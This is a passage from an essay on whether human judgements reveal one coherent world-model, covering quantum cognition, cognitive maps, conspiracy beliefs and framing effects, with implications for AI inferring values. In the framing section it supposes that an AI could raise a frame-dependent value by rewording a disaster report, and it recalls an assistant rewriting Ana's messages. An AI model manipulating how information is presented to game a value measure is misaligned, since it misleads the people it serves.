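Quantum models of judgement do without coherent beliefs. They use the mathematics of quantum theory but don't assume that quantum physics plays a role in the brain. In the simplest version, a person's state of mind is an arrow on a flat surface, and each possible answer is a line. The probability of giving an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's line. After the person answers, the arrow moves to that answer's line, and the next question starts from there.

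Suppose the description of Linda leaves the arrow 30° from "feminist" and 75° from "bank teller", with 45° between those two lines. If people consider "bank teller" directly, its probability is cos² 75°, or about 0.07. If they first decide that Linda is a feminist, which has probability 0.75, the probability of "bank teller" becomes cos² 45°, or 0.5. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.375 for "feminist and bank teller", far above the 0.07 for "bank teller" alone. No joint distribution could produce this result, because in any joint distribution "bank teller" is at least as likely as "feminist and bank teller".

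The model needs a rule for which part of a conjunction people consider first, and Busemeyer and colleagues assumed that people start with the more likely part. The same rule gives 0.53 for "feminist or bank teller", below the 0.75 for "feminist", so the model also produces the disjunction fallacy. But in this example the model doesn't match the first row of the table, because 0.75 + 0.07 − 0.375 − 0.53 is about −0.09, while the same sum for people's estimates is zero on average.

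The main argument for quantum models concerns the order of questions, as *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (2024) explains. People answer a pair of questions differently depending on which comes first, and the model predicts this because each answer moves the arrow. It also makes an exact prediction, known as the QQ equality:

P(yes to A, then yes to B) + P(no to A, then no to B) = P(yes to B, then yes to A) + P(no to B, then no to A)

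In other words, the order may change how often people say yes to each question, but not how often their two answers match. On a flat surface, this is because whichever answer someone gives first, the arrow moves onto a line at the same fixed angle to the line for the matching second answer. The probability of a match depends only on that angle, which is the same in both orders.

Zheng Wang, Busemeyer and colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys in 2014 and found that it held well. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* stresses that the prediction has no adjustable numbers, so nobody could have tuned it to fit. This is impressive, but it does not require a quantum explanation. Suppose that Ana, when answering her Sunday questions about her friend, privately thinks that work is going well in 70% of weeks and home life in 50%, with her two views agreeing in 70% of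 weeks. She answers honestly, except that in a random fifth of weeks she repeats her first answer to the second question without thinking. She will say home life is going well in 50% of weeks if that question comes first and 54% if it comes second. Yet her answers match in 76% of weeks in either order, because they match whenever she repeats herself and in 70% of the other weeks. So the equality holds exactly for someone who has coherent views but sometimes repeats an answer without thinking.

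The equality also bears on contextuality, meaning dependence on context that changes in the rates of yes cannot explain. If answers match equally often in both orders, the correlation is the same in both, and the formula for questions in a ring gives an excess of −Δ, which is never above zero. So the best evidence for quantum models comes from data that are not contextual in this strong sense. This fits what Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala found in their 73 pairs of survey questions.

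*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) proves, much more generally, that essentially any data from questions asked in sequence will fit a classical model in which answering changes a hidden state. Order effects and the fallacies rule out only ordinary Bayesian models in which answering a question leaves the person's state unchanged. To exclude classical models completely, researchers would need to have people make two decisions in parallel and find correlations too strong for any classical model. Those experiments would face the same problem as the contextuality experiments, because one decision can influence the other when the same person makes both.

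Simple quantum models also have trouble with repeated questions. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* describes how someone who says yes to A, then answers B, will typically say yes again if asked A a second time. But in a simple quantum model of the Linda example, a person who has called her a feminist and then a bank teller has only a 50% chance of calling her a feminist again. Tull and Ozawa point out that the usual quantum models cannot combine order effects with this kind of consistency. More general ones can, but they lose much of the simplicity that made quantum models attractive.

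### The 2020 election experiment

Huang and colleagues compared the approaches using judgements collected online just before the 2020 US presidential election. They recruited 1,451 people, of whom 1,162 gave usable data. Each person used a slider from 0 to 100 to answer 78 questions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning three states. The states were either Ohio, Missouri and Michigan or Georgia, Montana and Nevada. The questions covered single results, conjunctions, disjunctions and conditional probabilities.

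About 59% of conjunction judgements were higher than the judgement for at least one of the two parts, and 53% of disjunction judgements were too low. People who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers committed both fallacies less often.

The most surprising result was that participants' probabilities for a Biden win and a Trump win in the same state added up to about 1.2. The questions named the rival candidate and never used the word "not", so participants may not have noticed the contradiction. The chance of a third candidate winning can't explain the excess, because it would have pushed the total below 1. Huang and colleagues suggest that a Trump supporter might expect Biden to win Michigan and still be unwilling to give Trump a low number.

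Misreading and the standard Bayesian sampler both pull estimates towards 0.5 equally from above and below, so in both models the two probabilities add up to 1 on average. The election data therefore count against both models in their current form. The first and fourth rows of the table held up, with evidence ranging from weak to strong. The last row did not hold, although the noise model requires it to.

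Huang and colleagues propose a two-stage model called the quantum sequential sampler. The first stage supplies a probability, which may include a quantum interference term like the one that raised "feminist and bank teller" above. In the second, the person starts from a spread of possible ratings around the middle of the scale and shifts up or down as evidence accumulates, possibly with a bias in one direction. Roughly, the bias adds the same amount *b* to every judgement, so the judgements for an event and its negation add up to 1 + 2*b*. A total of 1.2 corresponds to a *b* of about 0.1. In the first row of the table *b* cancels, which explains how people can pass that test and fail this one.

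They compared models by BIC, a measure of misfit that penalizes adjustable numbers, so lower is better.

| Model | Adjustable numbers per person | Average BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0 | 718.4 |
| Bayesian sampler | 9 | 662.9 |
| Sequential sampler without interference | 9 | 618.3 |
| Sequential sampler with interference | 10 | 616.5 |

The full model beats the Bayesian sampler by 46 points, but 45 of those come from the new response stage, which is entirely classical. Interference adds less than 2, though it matters more for some people than for others. It significantly improved the fit for 576 of the 1,162 participants, when chance would produce about 58, and for 95 under a much stricter test. It also helped predict judgements that the researchers had held back from the fitting. However, both older models explain the conjunction fallacy with a less reliable response stage for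 conjunctions, and the researchers did not test a classical sequential sampler with this feature. It might account for some of the improvement they attribute to interference.

The advantage over the Bayesian sampler does not hold in every test either. The Bayesian sampler predicted held-back disjunctions slightly better, and the two models did about equally well on Zhu and colleagues' earlier data about weather.

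An obvious repair for the Bayesian sampler is a lopsided prior. Suppose people draw three samples and add 1.5 imaginary successes but only half a failure for whichever event the question names. The estimates for an event and its negation then always add up to 6/5, or 1.2. Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements*, argue for such a prior based on five experiments with dice, but their participants leaned towards low estimates, whereas the election judgements were too high. Tee, Sundh and Chater, in *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases*, looked for lopsided priors in four older experiments and two new ones, and found priors that were close to symmetric. If the prior has to favour low estimates for dice, high estimates for elections and neither for weather, it describes the bias without explaining much.

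### GPT-5 on the same questions

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) put the election questions to GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025. They ran it 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one of the human participants.

| | Humans | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
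| Conjunction judgements with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Disjunction judgements with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 1 for the two candidates' chances in a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance from 1 for the four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |

The human figure in the last row is remarkable because someone who left the slider at 50 for all four results would have been off by only 1.

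GPT-5 almost never rated a conjunction above both of its parts, but humans often did. Huang and colleagues report that these double errors made up 62% of human conjunction errors, while Imannezhad and colleagues report 37% for about half of the same people, so one paper may have swapped the categories. Either figure is a problem for the original quantum model, which allows a conjunction to exceed only its less likely part. Imannezhad and colleagues note that GPT-5's few errors fit that model better than human errors do, but caution that they may be too rare to tell.

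GPT-5's near-perfect totals are weaker evidence of coherent beliefs than they look. The researchers let it see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single results came first. When it gave Trump's chance in Ohio, it could see any answer it had already given for Biden and subtract that from 100. By the time it reached most of the conjunctions, it could no longer see those answers, and it made errors in almost a fifth of the conjunctions. As with the raffle tickets, knowing a rule about numbers can be enough to produce coherence. The comparison also suggests that a language model playing a person is a poor guide to that person's pattern of errors.

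### Recovering a person's beliefs from their answers

If misreading or sampling causes the incoherence, we can correct for it. Suppose that Ana's estimates of P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) average 0.1 over many questions. If she misreads all questions equally often, her misreading rate *d* is 0.1. If her estimates that her friend will move home average 0.30, her underlying belief is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.8, or 0.25. For a question like this, the correction is the same whether she misreads instances or adjusts for a small sample. If her estimates for an event and its negation add up to more than 1, we can subtract the excess in a similar way, at least roughly.

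These corrections need many answers, because single answers vary so much. They also need a separate estimate of the bias for each topic, as the contrast between weather and elections shows. And they assume the coherence we are looking for. The formula will turn any estimate into a "belief", so we need to test whether the corrected beliefs satisfy laws of probability that were not used in the correction. The addition rule in the first row of the table holds in both the weather and the election data, but the rule for conditional probabilities in the last row holds in only one of them.

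If the quantum account is right, no correction will produce a joint distribution over the answers, because there is none. There would still be one model, with a starting state and a fixed set of lines, and it would predict the person's answers in any order. But it would not contain a single probability that Linda is a feminist bank teller, only one for each order of considering "feminist" and "bank teller". To compute Ana's expected utility from such a model, we would have to decide what she should think about first. Tull and Ozawa's classical alternative has an ordinary distribution over hidden states, but answering changes the state, so with that model we would have to decide whether Ana's view is the one she held before the question or the one she holds after it.

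The evidence so far favours correcting the readout. A classical response stage accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the election data, and coherent beliefs with a simple readout can reproduce even the QQ equality. Incoherent judgements therefore do not rule out a coherent model underneath. But the distributions these methods recover cover only two kinds of weather or the results in three states. A person could have a coherent distribution for each topic without having one that covers them all.

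## Do people reason with one model of the world or with several?

If people have one model that covers everything, it should be easiest to find in their knowledge of space. A map is a simple model that gives every place one position, and all distances and directions follow from the positions. Ian Moar and Gordon Bower (1983), in *Inconsistency in Spatial Knowledge*, asked people in Cambridge, England, to estimate the angles at which local streets met. Some of the streets formed triangles. People remembered each corner as closer to a right angle than it was, and their estimates for a triangle added up to more than the 180° that any triangle on a flat map must have.

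*Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) attributes errors like this to the devices people use to organize what they remember, such as grouping places into regions and relating them to reference points, and not just to random forgetting. But people could still have a consistent map and distort it only when they report what it contains. Suppose someone's map contains a triangle with three angles of 60°, and whenever they report an angle they move it a third of the way towards 90°. They will report 70° three times, for a total of 210°, although the angles in their map add up to 180°.

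### A maze with wormholes

*Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) tested for a single map more directly by having people learn a place that no accurate flat map could show. Participants in headsets walked around a real room while seeing a hedge maze with eight objects in it. Two hidden "wormholes" in the corridors shifted them 6 or 10 metres to another part of the maze and turned them by 90°. The view was the same at both ends, so participants could not see the change. During training, they also walked from a home position to each object along paths without wormholes, which gave them enough information to work out where each object was in the real room.

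In the test, participants walked to one object, the maze's hedges vanished, and they headed straight for where they thought another object was. Ten people who had learned an ordinary version of the maze were off by 4° on average. Ten who had learned the wormhole version were off by 37°, towards where the object would be if they had gone through the wormhole. Relying entirely on the wormhole route would have put them off by 45°.

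No map of the real room fits these answers. Participants always found the cactus when they started from home, but when they set out for it from the bookcase, they headed towards a spot 6 metres from where they had found it. The directions from the cactus to the bookcase and back should also be exact opposites, but participants' directions were 75° off. In a second experiment with 11 people, about two-thirds of the tests showed two neighbouring objects in reversed order. Only one participant in the two experiments reported anything odd about the wormhole maze, and people learned it about as quickly as the ordinary one.

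Warren and colleagues conclude that people remember a "labelled graph", a network of places joined by paths, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle for each junction. To find a shortcut, a person adds up the steps of a known route. This doesn't require assigning a position to any place, and the lengths and angles don't have to be consistent with each other.

Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, reanalysed the same data and defended the map. They listed the distances and turns that someone walking the maze would experience, including the wormholes, and had a computer find the positions on a flat surface that came closest to matching them all. The resulting map is badly distorted, with corridors that cross, but it gives every object a single position. It predicted people's shortcuts about as well as the graph did. In the first experiment the map's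 average error was 15° and the graph's was 12°, and in the second they were 2° and 6°. Warren and colleagues had rejected distorted maps because they assumed that a map must assign positions in the real room, but a map with its own coordinates can put the cactus in one place.

Baumann and Mallot also prefer the map because it needs only 82 numbers, compared with the graph's 162. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because they took the graph's lengths and angles from the maze rather than fitting them to participants' answers. Their method also produced two maps, and they kept the one that matched the participants better.

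Other work has not settled the question. *Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments* (Glennerster, 2020) reports another wormhole experiment in which the best model let separate regions rotate independently, which no single map allows. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* (Muryy and Glennerster, 2021) notes that pointing tasks cannot distinguish a graph from a map if the graph's lengths and angles are accurate enough.

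McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, found evidence for a map in a different kind of impossible space. Sixty-four people walked through two virtual rooms. For half of them, the rooms were each 4.1 metres long but overlapped by a metre, so both fitted into 7.2 metres. Nobody noticed the overlap. These people placed the objects on an overhead plan as if the rooms were shorter and did not overlap. Where the overlap reversed the direction from one object to another, they pointed 82° away from the correct direction on average, compared with 17° for people who had walked through ordinary rooms.

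McAvan and McNamara conclude that people had forced the space into an ordinary but incorrect map. However, the same people walked to the remembered positions of hidden objects about as accurately as the others, missing by 34 centimetres compared with 32. They would probably have done worse if they had followed a map that made each room half a metre too short. McAvan and McNamara also suggest that people keep a consistent map of each room and an overall map that does not agree with the room maps.

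### Adding a switch

Even if people do use several maps, there is a general reply on behalf of the single model. We can treat all of a person's sub-models, together with the rule that selects among them, as one larger model. If *s* is the sub-model in use and P*ₛ* gives the probabilities of answers under it, then

P(answer | context) = Σ P(*s* | context) · P*ₛ*(answer)

This reply can fit any behaviour if there are no limits on the rule, just as giving Ana's answers a different label in each context always produced a joint distribution. The reply is informative only if the rule is simple enough to predict new cases, such as "use the map of the room you are in".

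Even a simple rule for switching between models leaves a difficulty, because the switch is a fact about the person and not about the world. Someone who wants to reach the cactus doesn't care which of their maps they use to get there. The larger model therefore helps with the pointers problem only if its sub-models share the variable that the person cares about. In the maze they do, since every candidate model includes the cactus and they disagree only about where it is. An AI guide with an accurate plan of the maze could take the person to the cactus without knowing whether they have a map, a graph or several maps.

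### Simulating what objects will do

Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding*, proposed that people predict how objects will move using something like the physics engine of a video game. In their account, a person judging whether a tower of blocks will fall imagines the scene running forward several times, each time from a slightly different starting point because they are unsure exactly where the blocks are. They then judge by how often the tower falls. The model's predictions closely matched people's judgements about the towers.

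If people judge physical events this way, they should not commit the conjunction fallacy about them. Every imagined run in which a cannonball hits a sphere and the sphere lands on grass is also a run in which the sphere lands on grass, so counting runs can never make the combination more likely than the landing alone.

In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed 60 people clips of a pink sphere falling towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew towards its path. Each clip stopped after 0.7 seconds, before the two could collide. People saw each of eight scenes twice, with other scenes in between. On average, they put the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass at 37%, but the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere *and* the sphere would end up on the grass at 45%. A second experiment, with 180 people, found a gap of the same size with three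 different wordings. One of these asked whether "both will happen", so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

A third experiment tried other scenes. The gap was 10 percentage points for two balls flying out of tubes towards a bucket, 4 for a single ball that might bounce off a backstop into a tube, and 5 for a picture of a tower, where the longer question added that a certain block was heavy. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* also found the error in some new scenes but not all.

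The Bayesian sampler, the model in which people combine a few imagined instances with a prior, could produce errors in this direction. The average ratings were all below 50%, so if people draw fewer samples for conjunctions, the prior will raise those ratings more. But if this were the shared cause, we would expect people who make large errors about Linda to make large ones about physics too. Ludwin-Peery looked for such correlations in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors* and found them only within some groups of problems. The size of people's errors about physics was not correlated with the size of their errors about Linda or dice.

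Bass and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, propose a cause specific to physics: people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. Someone asked about the sphere and the grass may imagine only the sphere, which then falls into the hole. If the question mentions the cannonball, they imagine that too, and it can knock the sphere onto the grass. Bass and colleagues report an excellent fit to the earlier data. Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman (2025), in *The Capacity Limits of Moving Objects in the Imagination*, found that people seem able to move only one object at a time in imagination, which would explain why they need to leave things out. The tower is harder to explain by partial simulation, because nobody can imagine the whole tower without the block in question.

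On this account, people have one body of physical knowledge, and the question determines how much of it they use. This resembles Wentworth's comparison of a world-model to a program that computes only what it needs. But Wentworth's agent leaves out only what cannot affect its decision, whereas these participants left out a cannonball that could change the outcome. The switching rule is at least simple, since people include whatever the question mentions. Someone who wants the sphere to land on the grass also wants this whether or not they have thought of the cannonball, so a helper that simulates the whole scene can give them a better estimate of whether it will land there.

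### Explanations that coexist

Maps and simulations of the same scene mostly contain the same objects. Two explanations of the same event may have few variables in common.

In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions* (2012), Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked adults with years of science education to judge statements true or false as fast as they could. Some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", had the same answer in science and in the theories children form for themselves. Others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", had different answers. In all ten subjects tested, from astronomy to genetics, people were slower and less accurate on the second kind. Shtulman and Valcarcel conclude that people keep their childhood theories after learning the scientific ones.

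A delay is weak evidence for a whole second theory, though, because an old association between "sun" and "moves" could cause it too. A single larger model with a switch could also explain the delay, if the early intuition answers first and scientific knowledge overrides it when there is time. What a person values could still depend on whether the intuition or the scientific knowledge is in use. Young children often treat things that move by themselves as alive and leave out plants. If an adult says that living things matter, and this early idea still affects their quick judgements, "living things" might cover fewer things in a hurried choice than in a considered one. The disagreement would then be about what "living things" means, and an accurate model of plants would not settle it.

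Cristine Legare and Susan Gelman (2008), in *Bewitchment, Biology, or Both*, studied two explanations of illness that people hold openly, biology and witchcraft. Their 366 participants, aged from five to adulthood, came from two Sesotho-speaking communities in South Africa where both Western medicine and traditional healing were available. People of all ages commonly accepted biological explanations, but many also accepted witchcraft, often for the same illness. Lack of biological knowledge did not explain the belief in witchcraft, and adults endorsed it the most.

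These beliefs don't necessarily require a switch. A person can believe that a virus causes AIDS and that a witch led a particular victim to an infected partner. An ordinary joint distribution can represent this as a single causal chain from witchcraft to exposure to infection. Other people may use biology at the clinic and witchcraft at a funeral without connecting them. In both cases the person wants to be well, and medicine can help with that. But someone who believes in witchcraft may also want to be free of another person's malice, which curing the infection doesn't achieve. If witchcraft does not exist, this second wish, like the wish to please ancestral ghosts, concerns a variable that corresponds to nothing outside the model.

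### Two theories of the thermostat

Willett Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Americans about their heating and found two folk theories. In the feedback theory, a thermostat senses the temperature and turns the furnace on or off to keep the room at the chosen setting. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a car's accelerator, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. The feedback theory is correct for an ordinary furnace, but Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held the valve theory. The valve theory still correctly predicts that higher settings burn more fuel.

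The study mainly shows that different people hold different models, not that one person holds two, but it also illustrates how much an observer's conclusions about a person's values can depend on which model they think the person holds. Suppose Ana comes home to a cold house and turns the thermostat up to 30°C. If she holds the feedback theory, this suggests she wants the room at 30°C. If she holds the valve theory, she may want 20°C as soon as possible, in which case an AI that assumed the feedback theory would overheat her house. If she used the valve theory when cold and the feedback theory when reading her fuel bill, the AI would need to know which she was using when she touched the dial. But both theories include room temperature and fuel cost, so once the AI has worked out what she wants for those, it can run the furnace without the valve theory.

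Kempton describes these beliefs as theories, but psychologists have long disagreed about whether such beliefs are theories. Michael McCloskey argued in the 1980s that people without training in physics share a fairly coherent theory of motion, in which a moving object carries an internal force that gradually runs out. The education researcher Andrea diSessa replied that their knowledge comes "in pieces". He thinks people have many small intuitions, such as that more effort gives more result, and that the situation determines which ones they use. The valve theory could be the intuition about effort applied to a dial.

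The two views make different predictions about how consistent people's answers will be. In *The Changing Meanings of Force* (2002), Ioannides and Vosniadou asked Greek children many questions about force and could assign most of the children to one of a few consistent meanings of the word. DiSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence Versus Fragmentation in the Development of the Concept of Force*, ran a similar study with American students and found much less consistency. The result may depend partly on how researchers ask the questions and how much variation they allow before they call someone's answers inconsistent.

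For the search for a world-model, whether a person has theories or many small intuitions matters more than how many theories they have. If someone has two theories, we can check which variables appear in both. But a person with hundreds of small intuitions may have no lasting variable for force. We could still write their knowledge as one model with a switch, but nearly all of that model would be the rule for which intuition applies when.

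### Lewis's street and railway

The philosopher David Lewis gave a well-known example of divided beliefs in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were in fragments and that different fragments guided him on different occasions, never all at once. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly north-east to south-west.

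Lewis's earlier state differs from being unsure which way the street ran, because he describes himself as holding each of his three beliefs outright. At most two of them can be true, so in any joint distribution their probabilities add up to no more than 2, and a coherent person cannot be more than two-thirds confident in every one. Someone torn between two maps would therefore doubt at least one of the beliefs, whichever question they heard.

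In the formula for a larger model, an uncertain person's weights on their sub-models change only with evidence, while a fragmented person's weights also change with the question they are considering. Only the uncertain person has a single set of beliefs about the street. But all of Lewis's fragments were about the same street and the same railway. If he wanted to walk to the station, his goal was clear even when his route was not, and looking at a map would have corrected his beliefs without changing the goal.

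### Incompatible conspiracy theories

Researchers have argued for more than a decade over whether believers in conspiracy theories hold contradictory beliefs of this kind. In *Dead and Alive*, Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton (2012) found that the more people believed that Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more they also believed that she had been murdered. They suggested that both claims fit a broader conviction that the authorities are hiding the truth, and that this conviction matters more to believers than whether the claims contradict each other.

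However, coherent people would produce the same correlation. Suppose everyone agrees that if there was a cover-up, the chance that Diana was murdered is 60% and the chance that she faked her death is 10%, and that neither happened otherwise. Someone who gives a cover-up a 10% chance will give the two theories 6% and 1%. Someone who gives it 90% will give them 54% and 9%. Belief in the two theories rises together across people, although nobody's probabilities add up to more than 100%.

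Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) review two related published criticisms in *Still very much dead and alive*. One is that it can be reasonable to take several incompatible possibilities seriously, as when you think your keys may be in the front door or in the kitchen. The other comes from van Prooijen and colleagues (2023), whose four studies showed that the correlations between beliefs in incompatible theories came mostly from sceptics who rejected both. On average, fewer than 3% of their participants agreed with both.

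Miani and colleagues agree that correlations are the wrong measure. They treat each rating as a probability, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". If two theories cannot both be true, the ratings should add up to no more than 1, and the size of the violation is

*I* = (P(A) + P(B) − 1) / √2

or zero if the sum is 1 or less. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, give a score of about 0.21, and the highest possible score is about 0.71. They applied this to eight earlier studies with 8,590 participants, including those of van Prooijen and colleagues. Among people who scored above the midpoint on a general measure of belief in conspiracies, 58% broke the limit at least once, compared with 11% of the rest. At the very top of that measure, their statistical model puts the chance at 91%.

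These numbers are less at odds with the earlier 3% than they seem. A person counts towards the 91% if they break the limit on any of the three to eight pairs of theories in their study. The conversion to probabilities also makes the limit easy to break. On a five-point scale, "agree" becomes 0.75 and the midpoint becomes 0.5, so someone who agrees with one theory and is undecided about the other totals 1.25. People also often exceed 1 on topics that don't involve conspiracies, as they did for Biden and Trump. The strong link with belief in conspiracies is more informative than the rate itself.

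The measure could account for part of that link, because someone who rejects both theories cannot exceed the limit. Miani and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which 469 Americans gave explicit probabilities for explanations of invented events. In one story, a politician's eight-year-old daughter disappears from ski school and returns three days later. For half of the stories, each participant rated a claim and its exact denial. Those two probabilities must add up to 1, so rejecting both is also an error.

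| Explanations rated | Did stronger belief in conspiracies predict more frequent errors? | Did it predict larger errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Her father secretly held her; she escaped from forced labour | Yes, most strongly | Yes |
| Her father secretly held her; he did not | Yes | No |
| She fell from a cliff; she did not | Yes | No |
| She fell from a cliff; an avalanche caught her | No | No |

Miani and colleagues infer that people who believe in conspiracies check less carefully whether their answers fit together, which explains the errors about a claim and its denial even when the claim is about a cliff. They also infer that these people give high ratings to anything that suits their view of the world, which explains the first row.

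The evidence for less careful checking is stronger. In the example, the pairs in the first and last rows are not strictly incompatible. An avalanche can carry a child over a cliff, and a father who is secretly holding his daughter could also force her to work. A coherent person could therefore assign each explanation in such a pair a probability above 50%. The first row may partly reflect how easily believers in conspiracies imagine several plots at once.

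People could also give incoherent answers from a single model if they report its contents in an unusual way, which would explain much of this. Suppose a person is 80% confident that the authorities are lying about Diana. Whenever they hear a theory that accuses the authorities, they report that confidence instead of working out the probability of the theory itself. They will give 80% to murder and 80% to a faked death, and both answers come from one stable belief about the cover-up. This fits Miani and colleagues' report that in interviews, people who accept two incompatible theories dwell on the distrust of authority that the theories share and play down the details that conflict. It also fits the finding that pointing out the conflict failed to talk people out of such pairs, since many people reinterpreted the claims so that they no longer clashed.

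A useful test would be to ask people how probable it is that both theories are true. People whose answers express distrust should still give a high number, unless the obvious conflict makes them consider the details. People who hold the two theories in separate fragments should change their minds, as Lewis did, when the question brings the fragments together.

If the readout explanation is right, such a person probably cares about whether the authorities are honest, and an AI could look into that without deciding which theory they "really" believe. But the details matter to some people. A friend of Diana's who hoped she was still alive would care about whether she was, and the ratings conflict on that question. To weigh that hope against anything else, an AI would need a single probability that she was alive, which the ratings do not provide.

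## Do framing effects change what people value or only how they see the options?

In the examples so far, people's beliefs have shifted or conflicted while their goals mostly stayed the same. Someone in the maze wants to reach the cactus whichever map they use. In framing effects, people choose differently between the same options when the description changes. These effects are harder to deal with because the preference itself seems to change.

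If someone's values are a function *u* of states of the world, two descriptions of the same state *s* both have the value *u*(*s*), so the person should make the same choice whichever one they hear. Decision theorists call this requirement description invariance. Wentworth's agent meets it automatically, because the wording of a question is not normally one of the variables it cares about.

### The disease problem

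The best-known violation comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill about 600 people, and to choose between two programmes with exactly known consequences. A second group read the same story with the programmes described differently.

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
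|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 22% |

Both rows describe the same two programmes. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently with the other wording.

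Later studies found the effect again, but smaller. Cohen's *d* is a standard measure of the gap between two groups, and the original percentages convert to a *d* of about 1.2. The "Many Labs" project, published as *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological effects, including this one, in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports a *d* of 0.60 for that project and 0.69 for its own survey of 88,181 people in 47 countries. A *d* of 0.69 would result if 65% of people chose the certain programme with one wording and 35% with the other.

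These studies showed each version to different people. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, gave the same people both versions in turn. The programme with a certain outcome got 71% of choices when the wording described lives saved and 55% when it described deaths, but only about 20% of participants individually showed the effect. Some of the others may have noticed the similarity and repeated their first answer. The figures exclude the nearly half of participants who failed a comprehension question.

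Three explanations of framing effects disagree about what people's values take as inputs. Applied to the disease problem, they come to this:

| Explanation | Inputs to the value function | What the wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reference point | Lives gained or lost, compared with a reference point | The reference point |
| Information in the wording | Number of survivors | Beliefs about the programmes |
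| Competing considerations | Number of survivors, whether some people are sure to live, whether everyone might live | How much each consideration counts |

### Valuing gains and losses

The first explanation comes from Tversky and Kahneman's own prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point that a description can move. People tend to compare outcomes with 600 deaths when they read "saved" and with no deaths when they read "die". Each additional life gained or lost matters less to them than the one before, and losses matter more than gains of the same size.

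Suppose, for example, that gaining *x* lives is worth √*x* and losing *x* lives is worth −2√*x*. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which we can ignore here.) With the first wording, the certain programme is worth √200, or 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2. With the second, the certain programme is worth −2√400, or −40, and the gamble is worth two-thirds of −2√600, or −32.7. The person therefore prefers the certain programme in the first case and the gamble in the second.

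The state in which 200 people live and 400 die has a value of 14.1 under one description and −40 under the other, so the value cannot be a function of the state alone. An AI that tried to maximize this value could raise it just by rewording the report of a disaster. This is similar to what the assistant did when it rewrote Ana's messages, except that the AI would not have to say anything false.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems suggests that the reference point can hide what people care about. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

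- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every case. When the researchers showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. In a version with real payoffs, 60% still chose the worse pair, so carelessness about imaginary money doesn't fully explain the error. This suggests that people wanted more money all along, but choosing separately kept them from seeing how to get it.

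The disease problem has no such resolution. Tversky and Kahneman compare framing effects to the way mountains' relative heights seem to change with the viewpoint, but they acknowledge that preferences have no standard comparable to a mountain's true height. Someone who discovers that they prefer the certain programme in one frame and the gamble in the other may not know which preference to give up.

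The main objection to prospect theory here is that the framing effect depends heavily on details the theory doesn't cover. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers everyone. In most earlier studies, the effect disappeared when researchers described the certain programme in full, even though one version was still about saving people and the other about people dying. The effect reversed when they described the certain programme only by what would not happen, as in "400 people will not be saved" and "200 people will not die", and prospect theory has no rule for such phrases.

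DeKay and Dou (2024) found in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* that a simple score predicted choices well. A description scores +1 if it mentions only the good part of an outcome, −1 if it mentions only the bad part, and 0 if it mentions both. People tend to prefer the option with the higher score. In the original problem, the gamble scores 0 in both versions, while the certain programme scores +1 in the first and −1 in the second.

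This is not the whole explanation, because some of the framing effect remained even when both options were described in full. If it were, framing would mostly affect readout, with people responding to how pleasant a description sounds. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, confirmed that some of the effect remains in a sample of 1,697 people, 477 of whom saw only full descriptions. A reference point could explain the remaining effect.

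### What the wording reveals

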